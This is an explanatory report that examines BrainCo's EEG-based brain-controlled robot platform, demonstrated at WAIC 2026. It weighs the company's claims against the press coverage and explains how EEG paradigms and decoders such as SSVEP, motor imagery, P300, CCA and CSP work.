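# BrainCo's Thought-Controlled Robot Demonstration at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference

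## What BrainCo showed in Shanghai

BrainCo, a company from Hangzhou, makes brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which measure brain activity and turn it into commands for a device. On 17 July 2026 it presented one at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a large annual AI fair that opened in Shanghai that day. A person wearing a lightweight headset thought about grabbing a cup, and a robot arm grabbed it. In its press release, BrainCo (2026) said that the person pressed no button, spoke no command and made no movement. The arm also picked up an apple.

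The headset uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity. It is a non-invasive interface, meaning that all its sensors stay outside the body. Implanted interfaces, the best known of which is made by Elon Musk's company Neuralink, have sensors that a surgeon places inside the skull. BrainCo presented its system as a contribution to embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts through a physical body such as a robot.

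The demonstration used a system that BrainCo calls the Brain-Controlled Robot AI Platform in English and the Brain-Controlled Robot Training Platform in Chinese. It seems to be new, since BrainCo's January 2026 product brochure (BrainCo, 2026) lists prosthetic hands and legs, sleep aids and attention trainers for children, but no platform for controlling robots. Nearly everything public about the platform comes from BrainCo or from journalists repeating what BrainCo says, and the Chinese texts are much more informative than the English ones.

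### The platform and its users

BrainCo's Chinese launch announcement ran on the Beijing news site Qianlong. 千龙网's *脑控机器人训练平台，10分钟解锁意念控制* (2026) describes a platform made up of an EEG sensing system, a software package, and a robot, which the user can choose from other manufacturers' machines.

*WAIC现场：脑机接口走到十字路口，强脑科技选择搭一座桥* (2026), a technology column on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), describes the sensing in more detail. The system works with wet electrodes, which need a conductive gel and give a better signal, or dry ones, which are faster to put on and suit quick demonstrations. It records 32 separate streams of readings, called channels, at 250, 500 or 1,000 samples a second each, and sends the data to a computer over Wi-Fi.

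The software joins five steps that laboratories often handle with separate tools. The first is acquisition, the recording of the EEG. The second is the paradigm, the task a user performs so that the brain produces a recognisable signal. The platform has two kinds built in. In motor imagery, the user imagines moving a body part, such as the left hand. In the steady-state visual evoked potential (SSVEP) paradigm, the user looks at a light that flickers at a fixed rate, and the brain produces a response at the same rate that shows up in the EEG.

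In the third step, decoding, an algorithm assigns each stretch of EEG to one of the possible commands. A researcher chooses the algorithm in a graphical interface, adjusts its parameters and trains it with a click. The software then calculates how accurately the algorithm sorts signals already recorded. Laboratories can also plug in their own algorithms. The decoder outputs only a label, so in the fourth step, control mapping, the researcher decides which robot command goes with each label. In the fifth step, execution, the robot carries out the command. 网易 gives two examples of a mapping: looking at a light that flickers seven times a second means "grasp", and imagining a movement of the left hand means "turn left".

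As those examples show, the researcher sets up the link between signal and action, so a robot can grasp a cup because its user looked at a particular flickering light, even if the EEG contains no thought of grasping. BrainCo's release has the demonstrator "thinking about grabbing a cup", which may well describe what the person wanted but does not identify the signal that the headset picked up. Neither the release nor the Chinese announcement names the paradigm used on the stand.

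BrainCo is mostly offering convenience to people who build experiments of this sort. According to 网易, a researcher without the platform spends half an hour preparing the EEG equipment, records in one program, moves to MATLAB or Python to process the signals and train a decoder, and then reads the robot maker's documentation and writes code, line by line, to turn labels into commands. The researcher must rewrite that code for each new robot. The announcement names research and development teams working on brain-controlled robots as the intended users, and Gasgoo's *WAIC 2026* (2026), an English article that closely follows the Chinese announcement, names "the scientific community" as the target.

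Little of this appeared in the English headlines. TNW's *China's BrainCo showed a platform that lets you control robots* could give the impression that the platform was a gadget. On the hardware site Notebookcheck, Chien (2026), in *BrainCo unveils brain-controlled robot AI platform*, looked forward to humanoids feeding Cheetos to couch potatoes. The Chinese press also made mistakes. *聚焦WAIC｜意念控制机器人仅需10分钟？* (2026), from 紫牛新闻, the news service of the *Yangtse Evening Post*, opens with the claim that "ordinary people" can command a robot arm by thought within ten minutes. It later quotes the company, which applies the ten-minute figure to research and development staff without a BCI background.

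### What BrainCo claims

BrainCo gave different headline numbers in its English and Chinese announcements. The English release states that the "entire process takes under 200 milliseconds" but omits the ten-minute claim. That claim appears in the Chinese announcement, which doesn't include the speed figure, and in a BrainCo post on X on 16 July, reproduced by the South African technology site Stuff (2026).

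BrainCo does not say where its 200-millisecond latency starts or ends. The figure cannot literally cover the whole three-step process described in the release, because the first step is the user putting on the headset. Chien seems to have taken it to end when the computer transmits a command to the robot, while TNW called it the whole loop. Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University bought ten robotic hands, an earlier BrainCo product, in August 2025, and its equipment listing, *NeuroMaker Hand_脑科学人工智能机械手*, specifies a latency of under 200 milliseconds "from intent recognition to robotic hand activation". That measurement starts only after the system has recognised what the user wants, so it leaves out the time needed to collect and decode the signal. BrainCo may measure latency differently for the new platform.

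BrainCo promises that developers with no BCI experience can "unlock" control of a robot in ten minutes. It credits the built-in paradigms and algorithms, which save developers from writing their own. According to 网易, the researcher puts on the cap, opens the software and has control ten minutes later. This description leaves unclear whether the ten minutes include fitting the electrodes or calibration, the recording of a user's own signals to fit the decoder. BrainCo also doesn't define control, so the claim could cover a robot that obeys one command most of the time or one that reliably obeys six.

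The sources describe the platform's compatibility with robots differently. BrainCo's English release says the platform is "designed to work with" commercially available humanoids, robot arms and four-legged robot dogs. The Chinese announcement says it can already connect to all three types. The 网易 column reports working control interfaces for several robots and arms, but mentions robot dogs only among the models BrainCo will continue to add.

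BrainCo's English release applies the phrase "world's first" to an "Integrated Brain-to-Robot AI R&D Platform". The Chinese version makes a narrower claim, to the first integrated, graphical, one-stop AI research platform for the research and development of brain-controlled robots. The claim is about a way of packaging research tools and does not imply that nobody had controlled a robot with brain signals before. 网易 itself recalls the paralysed young man who took the kick-off at the 2014 World Cup in Brazil in a brain-controlled exoskeleton. TechRadar's *Chinese company BrainCo unveils first 'brain-to-robot' interface for controlling robots* omits the qualifiers.

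### Live, filmed and promised

An arm is the only robot that can be placed on the stand with some confidence. *强脑科技WAIC首发脑控机器人训练平台 打通“意念控制”到“灵巧操作”全链条* (2026), a report by the newspaper *Securities Daily* on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网), describes an on-site demonstration with a robot arm that could grasp a cup and an apple. The report mentions humanoids and robot dogs only as machines that the platform supports, and BrainCo's release makes the same distinction.

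Stuff described a company representative controlling an arm that poured and passed drinks and handed over food, then a full humanoid that did similar things at a distance, all as one demonstration. Chien, however, placed the humanoids and the table-mounted arms in BrainCo's debut video, and neither the release nor the *Securities Daily* report mentions drinks being poured or a humanoid moving. Stuff was most likely describing the video. A company can film a scene until it works and cut the rest, so the humanoid is weaker evidence than the arm. None of these accounts describes anyone steering a robot dog.

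Chien's article describes a BrainCo representative without a left hand operating a robotic hand from a distance, apparently just by thinking. It is unclear which system he was using. He may have been wearing an EEG cap and driving a separate robotic hand through the platform, or he may equally have been showing BrainCo's prosthetic hand, which was on the same stand and works on a different principle. According to the release, the prosthetic hand decodes "neural and electromyographic signals". Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles. The January brochure also describes a hand that detects the wearer's nerve and muscle signals.

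BrainCo has staged demonstrations of this second kind before. At the 2025 conference, an amputee, Gu, played the piano with the prosthetic hand. In its account of the event, BrainCo (2025), the company describes amputees controlling such devices "with their own neural signals", which readers could easily take to mean brain signals. A *China Daily* photograph accompanying *BCI tech moves beyond research labs* (Li, 2026) shows a BrainCo employee with a disabled right hand removing a pair of glasses with the prosthesis at a Beijing trade fair. Chien's wording also leaves unclear whether the 2026 scene took place on the stand or in the video. Without more detail, the scene cannot count as evidence that the platform drives a robotic hand from EEG.

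It is unclear how much of the arm's grasping the user controlled. In the scheme BrainCo calls Neuro-Embodied-AI, the BCI decodes an intent, an AI layer breaks a complex intent into steps, and the robot's own systems handle the physical movement. The user could have made only a single choice, with the arm finding the cup and closing its gripper by itself. BrainCo says the two tasks require "genuine precision", but if the work is divided as the company describes, the arm provides that precision, not the user.

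### The press coverage

The launch was widely covered, but most of the coverage is based on the press release and a report by Minxiao Chang in the *South China Morning Post*. The news aggregator Techmeme attributes the "world's first" claim to the company in its entry for Chang's report. TNW, TechRadar and TechNode credit the *Post*, and TNW also draws on the company's statement. *BrainCo demonstrates brain-controlled robot AI platform* (Wessling, 2026), in the trade publication *The Robot Report*, follows the release almost sentence by sentence but mistakenly says the demonstrator thinks about grabbing "a cap".

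Other citation chains are longer. InternetUA's *Роботом тепер можна керувати силою думки* (2026), a Ukrainian article, cites the agency RBC-Ukraine, which cites the website Interesting Engineering. In China, the *Securities Daily* and *Yangtse Evening Post* reports share whole paragraphs word for word, including the detail about the apple, though only the *Yangtse Evening Post* calls the platform the world's first. A repeated figure such as the 200 milliseconds therefore comes from a single source.

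TNW pointed out that "world's first" was BrainCo's description of itself. Stuff observed that a live demonstration cannot fully show what is possible, and that few companies show potential customers their failures. Most usefully, eWeek's *BrainCo Unveils EEG Platform That Lets Users Control Robots With Brain Signals* (2026), published on 21 July, noted that BrainCo had released no detailed data on how well the system works across different users and in real-world conditions.

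### What BrainCo did not disclose

The most serious gap is that neither the release nor the Chinese announcement gives the decoder's accuracy, meaning how often it picked the command the user meant. BrainCo could presumably supply a figure, since the software calculates one for every decoder a researcher trains. However, decoding recorded signals is an easier test than decoding live signals to control a robot.

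BrainCo's launch texts omit both the accuracy figure and the number of commands needed to interpret it. If the demonstrator only had to choose between a cup and an apple, two commands would have been enough, and random guessing would have been right about half the time. A given accuracy would be far more impressive with ten commands. The arm grasped a cup and an apple at least once each, but the texts omit the number of attempts and failures, so its success rate is unknown.

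BrainCo's hardware is better documented. The 网易 column describes the platform's sensing system in general as having 32 channels, which would give the electrode count if the demonstrator wore the full system. The release mentions only "a lightweight EEG headset" and does not specify whether its electrodes were wet or dry.

There is almost no information about the users. The release mentions only "a person". Stuff and Chien both wrote of a company representative, though they may have been referring to the video. An employee could have practised for weeks and used a decoder fitted to recordings from many sessions. If so, the demonstration is little guide to what a newcomer can do in ten minutes. BrainCo did not report how many people tried the system or whether it failed for any of them.

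The release and the announcement also give no price. They name types of robot but no makes or models, so a laboratory that already owns a robot arm could not tell from either text whether the platform would work with it.

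## What an EEG headset can pick up

BrainCo has not said which brain signal triggered the robot arm's grasp, but there are only a few candidates. EEG detects activity only when very large numbers of neurons produce it together, and researchers have found few ways for people to change that activity at will.

### From neurons to the scalp

Neurons signal one another by releasing chemicals at junctions called synapses. The chemicals open channels in the membrane of the receiving cell, and charged atoms flow through. Current enters the cell at one place and leaves it at another, so for tens of milliseconds the cell resembles a tiny battery. Neurons also fire electrical spikes, but these last only a millisecond or two and rarely coincide, so they contribute little to an EEG.

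A single cell's voltage is far too weak to detect from outside the head. But the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains many pyramidal cells, long neurons that stand side by side and point the same way. Their voltages add up when many of them receive input in the same rhythm, and mostly cancel when their timing is unrelated. In the simplest model, N synchronised cells produce N times the voltage of one cell, whereas N unsynchronised cells produce only about √N times as much. If 1% of the cells in a patch of ten million are synchronised, those 100,000 cells produce 100,000 times the voltage of one cell, while the other 9.9 million produce only about 3,150 times as much as one cell. EEG therefore reflects a synchronised minority of cells and misses most of the brain's activity.

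Even so, the total at the scalp is usually only 10 to 100 microvolts, or millionths of a volt. A 1.5-volt household battery supplies at least 15,000 times as much. The signal is this weak partly because the skull conducts electricity far less well than the brain beneath it or the skin above it. Only a small part of the current gets through, and that part spreads sideways through bone and skin. Each electrode therefore records a mixture from several centimetres of cortex, and its neighbour records almost the same mixture. Software can't fully undo the blurring, because many different patterns of activity inside the head would produce identical voltages on the scalp.

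Implanted electrodes largely avoid this problem. In *记者实测脑机接口，看“科幻”如何落地到临床* (Luo, 2026), a report for the *Beijing News*, the Tianjin University professor Ni Guangjian says that implants offer finer spatial resolution and a clearer signal, while non-invasive systems are safer and cover the whole brain. Ni expects EEG recordings to gradually catch up with implanted ones in quality. That may be optimistic, because better electrodes can reduce the noise but the skull will still blur the signal.

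### Electrodes, channels and samples

An electrode has to make contact through hair and a layer of dead skin, which conducts poorly. A wet electrode uses gel or salt water to carry the signal, but this leaves the wearer's hair messy and stops working well once it dries. A dry electrode presses directly on the skin, so the contact quality varies across the scalp and changes when the wearer moves.

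Headset designers often compromise when choosing electrodes. *A portable EEG signal acquisition system and a limited-electrode channel classification network* (2025), from Qufu Normal University in China, describes a ten-channel headset with soft foam electrodes on the forehead, where there is no hair, and spring-loaded, gold-plated electrodes elsewhere to reach through the hair. BrainCo's compromise is a "solid gel" electrode. In a brochure, the company says that it mass-produces the electrode and that the material overcame the difficulty of collecting accurate EEG on a large scale. The launch texts do not mention whether the headset in Shanghai used it.

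Electrode placement matters more than the number of channels. Researchers label positions by region and side. O stands for the occipital area at the back of the head, where the brain processes vision, and C for the central strip that runs over the top from ear to ear. Odd numbers are on the left and even numbers are on the right. A system that relies on vision needs electrodes around O1 and O2, and one that relies on imagined hand movements needs them around C3 and C4. The Qufu paper cites one experiment that reached 76% accuracy with three electrodes over the visual area, and another that reached about 86% while controlling a real robot with a single channel. The experiments differed, so their accuracies can't be compared directly, but they show that a few well-placed electrodes can be enough for a simple task.

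BrainCo's 32 channels would be more than enough to cover both areas. The extra electrodes let software subtract noise that neighbouring positions share and find the positions that work best for a particular person. They also make the headset slower to fit and add more contacts that can fail.

A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate. At 250 samples a second, the lowest of the platform's three settings, that limit is 125 hertz (Hz), or cycles a second. Most of the signals people use to control robots lie below about 40 Hz, so the lowest setting is sufficient. Raising the rate to 1,000 samples a second increases the data from 8,000 readings a second to 32,000 across all 32 channels. The higher rate helps with exact timing and with studying muscle noise, but adds very little information about what the user wants.

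### Blinks, jaws and necks

An electrode on the scalp picks up any voltage that reaches it, and the brain is often not the strongest source. The eyeball carries a steady voltage between its front and back. During a blink, the eyelid slides over the front of the eye and conducts some of that voltage to the forehead, producing a bump in the recording that can be several times larger than the surrounding EEG. When the eyes turn to one side, the voltage rises at one temple and falls at the other, so a recording can show where somebody is looking even if it contains no useful brain activity.

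Muscles are a wider problem. One of the main jaw muscles fans out across the temple, directly beneath the electrodes at the side of the head, and clenching the teeth adds strong electrical noise to those channels. The noise ranges from about 20 Hz to several hundred, overlapping the faster brain rhythms, so a filter cannot simply remove it. Neck muscles attach near the electrodes that record brain activity related to vision. Turning the head also shifts the electrodes against the skin, which causes sudden jumps in the voltage. BrainCo's Wi-Fi link removes the long cable to the computer but doesn't prevent these shifts.

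This contamination usually makes a decoder worse, but it can also make a decoder look better than it is. A decoder learns whichever features of the recording predict the right command, whether or not they come from the brain. If users slightly tense their jaw whenever they want the arm to grasp, the decoder will learn to detect the jaw tension. The arm will then respond very well because muscle signals are so strong, and the user and audience may not realize why. The same system would fail for a person with severe paralysis who could not tense those muscles.

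To check whether eye and muscle signals are controlling the device, researchers record the eyes and muscles with separate sensors during use and try to predict the commands from those recordings alone. If they can, the system may not depend on the brain. They can also leave out the electrodes closest to the eyes and jaw and see whether the user can still control the device. Neither BrainCo's release nor its Chinese announcement describes such a test. The 紫牛新闻 report says the process relies on no bodily movement, but an onlooker could not have seen a clenched jaw.

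Even a signal from the brain doesn't necessarily make a device "thought-controlled", because the term also describes what the user has to do. Closing the eyes strengthens an 8 to 13 Hz brain rhythm at the back of the head, which is easy to see even in a poor recording. If a robotic arm moved whenever this rhythm grew stronger, it would be responding to brain activity, but the user would be controlling it by closing their eyes.

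### Motor imagery

Most systems that control a robot with EEG use one of three paradigms: motor imagery, SSVEP or P300. *Review of Non-invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Continuous Motor Control* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three, along with hybrids that combine them.

For motor imagery to work, users should imagine how the movement feels while keeping the body part still. When a hand is at rest, many neurons in the part of the cortex that controls it fall into a shared rhythm of 8 to 13 Hz. Preparing, making or vividly imagining a movement breaks up this rhythm. The neurons stay active but stop working in step, so the voltage at the scalp shrinks.

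Each half of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so imagining a movement of the right hand weakens the rhythm mainly around C3, on the left, and imagining one of the left hand weakens it mainly around C4. The software keeps only frequencies of roughly 8 to 13 Hz, measures their power at both positions over a second or more, and compares it with the power at rest. If power drops by 40% at C3 but hardly changes at C4, the decoder will probably choose "right hand".

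Luo tried such a system at a stroke rehabilitation laboratory in Tianjin. Staff fitted a cap that resembled a fishing net, dripped salt water onto the electrodes and attached two pads to the reporter's forearm. They told Luo only to look at the screen and imagine making a fist. After a while, the pads began to stimulate the muscles, which made the fingers curl slightly. The decoder needed to recognise only one imagined action.

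Motor imagery usually provides two to four commands, most often imagined movements of the left hand, the right hand, both feet and the tongue. EEG can distinguish these because the brain areas that control them are far enough apart. Different movements of the same hand, such as grasping and pointing, involve areas that lie close together or overlap, so they are much harder to distinguish.

It also takes the most practice. Calibration often takes 20 minutes or more because the software needs many examples of each imagined movement. Users may also need several sessions to find a way of imagining that works, which nobody can demonstrate to them. Researchers commonly estimate that 15% to 30% of people fail to gain useful control. Even for those who succeed, the signal drifts with tiredness, mood and the position of the cap. Xu and colleagues say this instability limits how reliable EEG decoders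 are and how well they work for new users.

Motor imagery needs no flashing screen, and users can start a command whenever they like. The effort it takes can also be useful. *Review of active motor rehabilitation techniques with motor imagery based brain-computer interface* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes motor imagery's potential for stroke patients, whose attempts to drive a movement may help the brain rebuild damaged pathways.

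### Flickering lights

SSVEP requires much less of the user, who only has to look at one of several flickering lights or patches on a screen. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to every flash, so a 7 Hz light produces a 7 Hz wave in the EEG, often with weaker waves at multiples of that rate, such as 14 and 21 Hz. The wave is strongest at the back of the head, around O1 and O2.

The decoder checks which of the lights' flicker frequencies is strongest in the recording. This is fairly reliable because those frequencies are known in advance and the brain's other activity is not synchronized with the lights. A longer recording makes the frequencies easier to tell apart. One second of EEG contains seven cycles of a 7 Hz wave and eight of an 8 Hz wave, a difference that would be much harder to detect in a fraction of that time.

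Small systems have about four flickering lights, but researchers have built keyboards with 40 flickering keys. Users need hardly any training because they only have to look at the light or key they want. Some decoders need no calibration because they compare the EEG with sine waves at each flicker frequency, though a few minutes of recording from the user generally improves accuracy.

SSVEP fails when the user looks away, when lights flickering at similar rates are too close together, or when the user's eyes get tired. A user who glances at a light just to see what it does may activate the robot unintentionally. The flicker can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, and people who cannot control their gaze may find the system of little use.

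*Enhanced Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Based on SE-VEP Paradigm With Single Stimulus* (Yan, Ming and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to reduce both the interference and eye strain. It uses a single flickering block with four points around it. Looking at each point places the block in a different part of the visual field, which changes the EEG pattern, so one block can supply four commands. Users' average fatigue score was 2.8, compared with 4.1 for a conventional system. The best recording length for each command was 1.2 seconds.

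SSVEP uses brain activity, but in its ordinary form it reveals which of several lights the user is looking at, much as an eye-tracking camera would. The user can think about anything as long as their gaze and attention stay on the right light.

### P300

The P300 paradigm relies on the brain's response to surprise. The system briefly highlights the options one at a time in random order. The user waits for the one they want and may silently count its flashes. About 300 milliseconds after that option flashes, the voltage rises in a broad wave that is largest along the middle of the head, towards the back. Flashes of the other options produce a much smaller wave or none.

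The wave is only a few microvolts high, so background activity easily hides it in a single recording. To recover it, the system repeats each option's flash and averages the EEG that follows. Averaging keeps the response, which comes at about the same time after every flash, and reduces unrelated noise by a factor of the square root of the number of repetitions. Sixteen repetitions cut that noise to a quarter but take sixteen times as long as one.

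In 1988 Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin used this effect to let people spell words from a six-by-six grid. Their system flashed whole rows and columns, so it needed 12 flashes instead of 36 to cover every character. It identified the chosen character from the row and column that produced the response. P300 systems can so offer dozens of commands. Combining paradigms raises the number further, and Xu and colleagues cite a 2020 interface that used P300 and SSVEP together to offer more than 100.

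Users learn the task in minutes, and the decoder generally needs a short calibration. The paradigm's main weakness is that it is slow. Users must also concentrate throughout, and they may respond by mistake to a flash next to the one they want or miss a second flash that follows too soon after the first. The paradigm is better suited to choosing from a menu, such as a list of objects to fetch, than to steering a moving robot. Like SSVEP, it usually works best when the user looks straight at the chosen option.

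### Playing *Black Myth: Wukong*

Yansi Brain (岩思类脑), another company at the conference, disclosed its method, while BrainCo did not. Visitors played *Black Myth: Wukong*, a popular Chinese action game, with a lightweight helmet instead of a controller. 快科技's *告别键鼠手柄！WAIC展出脑机接口黑科技* (2026), an article on the portal ifeng, explains that lights flickering at different frequencies surrounded the screen. Players stared at different lights, and the system turned the resulting brain waves (SSVEP) into game commands.

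Suppose a light on the left flickers at 8 Hz and means "step left". When the player looks at it, an 8 Hz wave appears at the back of the head, and the helmet records it. The software recognises the frequency and sends the game the same instruction a controller would. To attack, the player looks at a light that flickers at a different rate. The game animates the blow, so the player does not have to imagine swinging a staff.

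The staff said a newcomer needed five minutes to calibrate the device and learn the basic controls. That is plausible for SSVEP, because the player would have no new mental skill to learn. During calibration, the player would typically look at each light a few times while the software recorded the response.

快科技 reports that players moved, cast spells and fought smoothly through a small boss battle. It does not give the number of lights, the error rate or the delay, and it acknowledges that fast, precise control still needs considerable work. The arrangement is also awkward for an action game, because players have to look at the lights around the edge to act, while the enemy is on the screen in the middle.

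羊城晚报's *Mind-Controlled Black Myth* (2026), a short video report that names only the parent company, Stonehill Technology, tells readers to forget controllers and "just control with your thoughts". It doesn't mention the lights, so a reader who saw only this report would imagine a very different machine. Most English accounts of BrainCo's robot arm are about as detailed.

### Which signal did BrainCo use?

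The 网易 column written from the conference does not link either of the platform's two built-in paradigms to the arm on the stand. At one point it refers to "several" paradigms, so there may be more than two.

The company's wording is ambiguous. The release says that the algorithms identify "motor or control intent". "Motor intent" sounds like motor imagery, but "control intent" could describe any command. The Chinese announcement carried by 千龙网 first describes the weak signals the brain gives off when a person intends to act, which again suggests imagined movement. It then says that the sensors collect signals related to "specific tasks", which could include looking at a flickering light. TechNode's *BrainCo demos thought-controlled robots at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a platform for turning "imagined actions" into physical ones. That may be a clue, but the article summarizes a newspaper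 report and is not a technical description.

Chien's description of the video does not settle the matter either. His article mentions no flickering lights, but one of the reports on the *Wukong* game also left them out, so the omission is only weak evidence that the robot demonstration didn't use them.

No account of the demonstration names the paradigm, but SSVEP is the best guess. It works for most people, needs little practice and gives fairly dependable results, all of which matter in front of a crowd. It would also make the ten-minute promise easier to keep, and 网易's example of a command for "grasp" is a light flickering at 7 Hz. This evidence is far from conclusive, because an experienced employee could have used motor imagery successfully, and 网易's example may be unrelated to the arm in Shanghai.

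If the demonstration used SSVEP, "thinking about grabbing a cup" is misleading, because the demonstrator only had to look at the right light and did not need to think about the cup. The release's claim that the person made "no physical movements" would also need qualifying, because choosing between lights normally means moving the eyes.

The phrase would be closer to the truth if the demonstrator used motor imagery, such as imagining closing a hand. Even then, the EEG would have shown something like "right hand", not "cup". BrainCo could have offered a choice between the cup and the apple by assigning one to each hand. If the cup was assigned to the right hand, imagining that hand closing would have fetched the cup, whatever the person imagined it holding.

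If the system used P300, it would have highlighted the cup and the apple, or pictures of them, in turn while the demonstrator waited for the cup. The demonstrator would at least have been paying attention to the cup itself. But the headset would have detected only that one of the highlighted items mattered to them, and the software would have identified which one from when it was highlighted.

A simpler system could also start an arm already instructed to pick up a cup once the wearer's concentration passed a single threshold. At a public event in Shanghai on 6 August, visitors with EEG devices switched on a popcorn machine and an electric fan by concentrating hard enough, according to the Shanghai government's *Hongqiao brain-computer interface cluster unveils new innovations* (2026). BrainCo sells attention trainers, so it has experience measuring concentration. Nothing suggests that BrainCo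 used this method in its demonstration, but the published descriptions do not rule it out.

In all four cases, somebody has prepared the options in advance, and the EEG only selects one. A user who wanted the arm to turn the cup upside down could not make it do so by thought alone unless the researchers had already created a command for it. Some laboratories are trying to read more from EEG, including what kind of object a person is seeing or imagining. BrainCo does not claim in its launch texts that the platform can do this.

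A visitor could have narrowed down which brain signals the system used by covering any lights or screens in front of the demonstrator. If the arm then stopped responding, the system probably used SSVEP or P300. If it continued, the visitor could have asked for the cup and the apple in an unpredictable order, because a simple measure of concentration could not have shown which object the demonstrator was choosing.

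## How brain signals become commands, and how fast

BrainCo has not published its decoder and says in its release only that "AI algorithms" identify the user's intent. Research groups have described their decoders in detail, and most follow the same steps. The software cleans the EEG, takes a short stretch of it, reduces that stretch to a few useful numbers and matches the numbers to a command. It then checks whether the match is good enough to move the robot. The methods below are standard in the field, and BrainCo may use them, variants of them or something else.

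### Filtering and windowing

*SSVEP-Based Brain-Computer Interface Controlled Robotic Platform With Velocity Modulation* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot arm that users steer by looking at lights flickering at 7, 8, 9 or 12 Hz. The software first filters out frequencies that cannot carry a command. One filter keeps 5 to 60 Hz, which covers the four flicker rates and their multiples up to the fifth. Another removes 50 Hz interference from the mains supply.

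Decoders for motor imagery usually keep a narrower frequency range. *When Should Deployed BCI Decoders Adapt?* (2026), which compares ways of updating such decoders, uses 8 to 30 Hz. This range includes the 8 to 13 Hz rhythm that weakens during imagined movement and a faster rhythm that tends to weaken with it.

Filtering takes computing power and also delays the signal, because a live filter can use only the signal that has already arrived. The delay grows as the filter gets narrower. Isolating a band 5 Hz wide typically adds a tenth of a second or more.

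The software then selects a window, the stretch of EEG it will use for its next decision. A live decoder repeatedly moves the window forward and decides again. *EEG-based brain-computer interface enables real-time robotic hand control* (Ding, Udompanyawit and colleagues, 2025) describes a finger-control system in which each window holds the latest second of EEG and a new decision comes every 125 milliseconds. Neighbouring windows therefore share seven-eighths of their data. When the user changes their mind, the window still holds mostly EEG from the old intention, so the decoder needs several more updates to detect the new one.

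### Matching a flicker

The usual method for SSVEP is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Each light flickers at a known rate, so the software can construct in advance the waves each light should produce, then check which set best fits the recording.

Zhang and colleagues' system puts the EEG in a table X, with one row for each of nine electrodes and one column for each sample. For each light i, it builds a second table, Yᵢ, containing a sine and a cosine wave at the light's flicker rate and at multiples of that rate. For the 7 Hz light, these are waves at 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 Hz. The software needs both sine and cosine because the exact lag between the light and the brain's response is unknown, and a mixture of the two waves can match any lag.

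CCA then looks for two sets of weights. The weights w blend the nine electrodes into a single signal, and the weights v blend the reference waves into another. The software chooses both to make the two signals as similar as possible:

ρᵢ = max over w and v of corr(wᵀX, vᵀYᵢ)

The result, ρᵢ, is a correlation between 0 and 1. If the four lights score 0.62, 0.34, 0.31 and 0.30, the first score is clearly the highest, so the arm moves in the direction assigned to that light. If all four scored about 0.3, the user would probably be looking elsewhere, and a system designed to avoid unintended movements would do nothing.

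This basic form of CCA needs no calibration, but it always finds some correlation, even in noise. With a very short recording, the software can find weights that make noise resemble almost any flicker, so the right light no longer stands out from the wrong ones.

### Separating imagined movements

The brain signals for an imagined movement differ too much from person to person for anyone to construct a reference wave, so the decoder has to learn from examples. The classic method for this is common spatial patterns (CSP).

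Suppose a user has imagined moving the left hand many times and the right hand many times. From each set, the software calculates a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each electrode's signal varies and how closely it varies with every other electrode's. Call the two tables C_L and C_R. CSP looks for electrode weights w that make this fraction as large as possible:

(wᵀ C_L w) / (wᵀ C_R w)

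The fraction divides the blended signal's power while the user imagines moving the left hand by its power while they imagine moving the right. The weights that make this fraction largest act as a virtual electrode whose signal is strong in the first case and weak in the second. Most of the weight usually falls near C3, where imagining the right hand moving weakens the rhythm. The weights that make the fraction smallest create a virtual electrode near C4 with the opposite response. The software keeps a few virtual electrodes of each type and takes the logarithm of their power.

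A linear classifier turns those numbers into a choice. With two of them, x₁ from near C3 and x₂ from near C4, it computes a score:

s = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b

A positive score means "right hand" and a negative one "left hand". The most common version, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), sets the weights a from the average features of each class and how widely the features vary. Suppose a₁ is −1, a₂ is 1, b is 0, and power is equal on both sides at rest. If power then falls by 40% near C3 and stays the same near C4, the score is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and the decoder picks the right hand. If power falls equally on both sides, the score is zero and the decoder has no basis for choosing.

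### Neural networks and pretrained models

CSP depends on someone first choosing the right frequency band. Filter-bank CSP repeats the analysis in several bands and keeps the most useful results. A neural network learns the filters, the electrode weights and the classifier together.

Ding and colleagues used EEGNet, a small network with only a few thousand adjustable values. Its first layer learns temporal filters, its second learns weights across electrodes, and later layers combine the results. The network takes one second of EEG from 128 electrodes, sampled 100 times a second (12,800 numbers), and returns a probability for each finger. On recorded data, it beat filter-bank CSP with LDA for most combinations of fingers. A larger version added only 1.21 percentage points for two fingers and 1.52 for three, so the EEG seems to limit performance more than the decoder's size does.

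The newest approach borrows its training method from large language models. Developers train an EEG "foundation model" on recordings from many people, often by hiding parts of the signal and having the model fill them in. These recordings don't need labels, so developers can use a lot of them. They then adapt the model to a specific task with a smaller set of labelled examples. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 55 such models, including LaBraM, trained on 2,500 hours of recordings, and REVE, trained on more than 61,000.

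Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this helps. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on 13 datasets and found that specialist decoders trained from scratch remained competitive on many tasks. In September, *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison, in which 30 foundation models generally outperformed 25 conventional decoders on most of 57 tasks. Both groups found that models with more parameters were not reliably better, but Chen and colleagues saw steady gains from more pretraining data.

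They also found that pretraining helped more, and more consistently, when more labelled data was available for the new task. A newcomer with ten minutes to spare can provide very little. Pretraining may be worthwhile even then, but the system still has to be calibrated to the person wearing the headset.

### Accuracy in live control

The finger study, from Carnegie Mellon University, is one of the best recent tests of how well these methods work with a robot. Participants imagined bending a finger of the right hand, and a robotic hand bent the finger that the decoder picked. When the choice was between thumb and little finger, the decoder was right in 80.56% of trials on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the index finger lowered accuracy to 60.61%, compared with 33% for guessing. With four fingers, the decoder was right less than half the time on recorded data, which Ding and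 colleagues judged too poor for controlling the hand.

Each of these trials lasted three seconds. The robotic hand began to move after the first second, bending whichever finger was ahead a little further at each update. The finger that had bent most by the end counted as the answer. An accuracy of 80% therefore reflects about 16 successive decisions, not the reliability of a single one.

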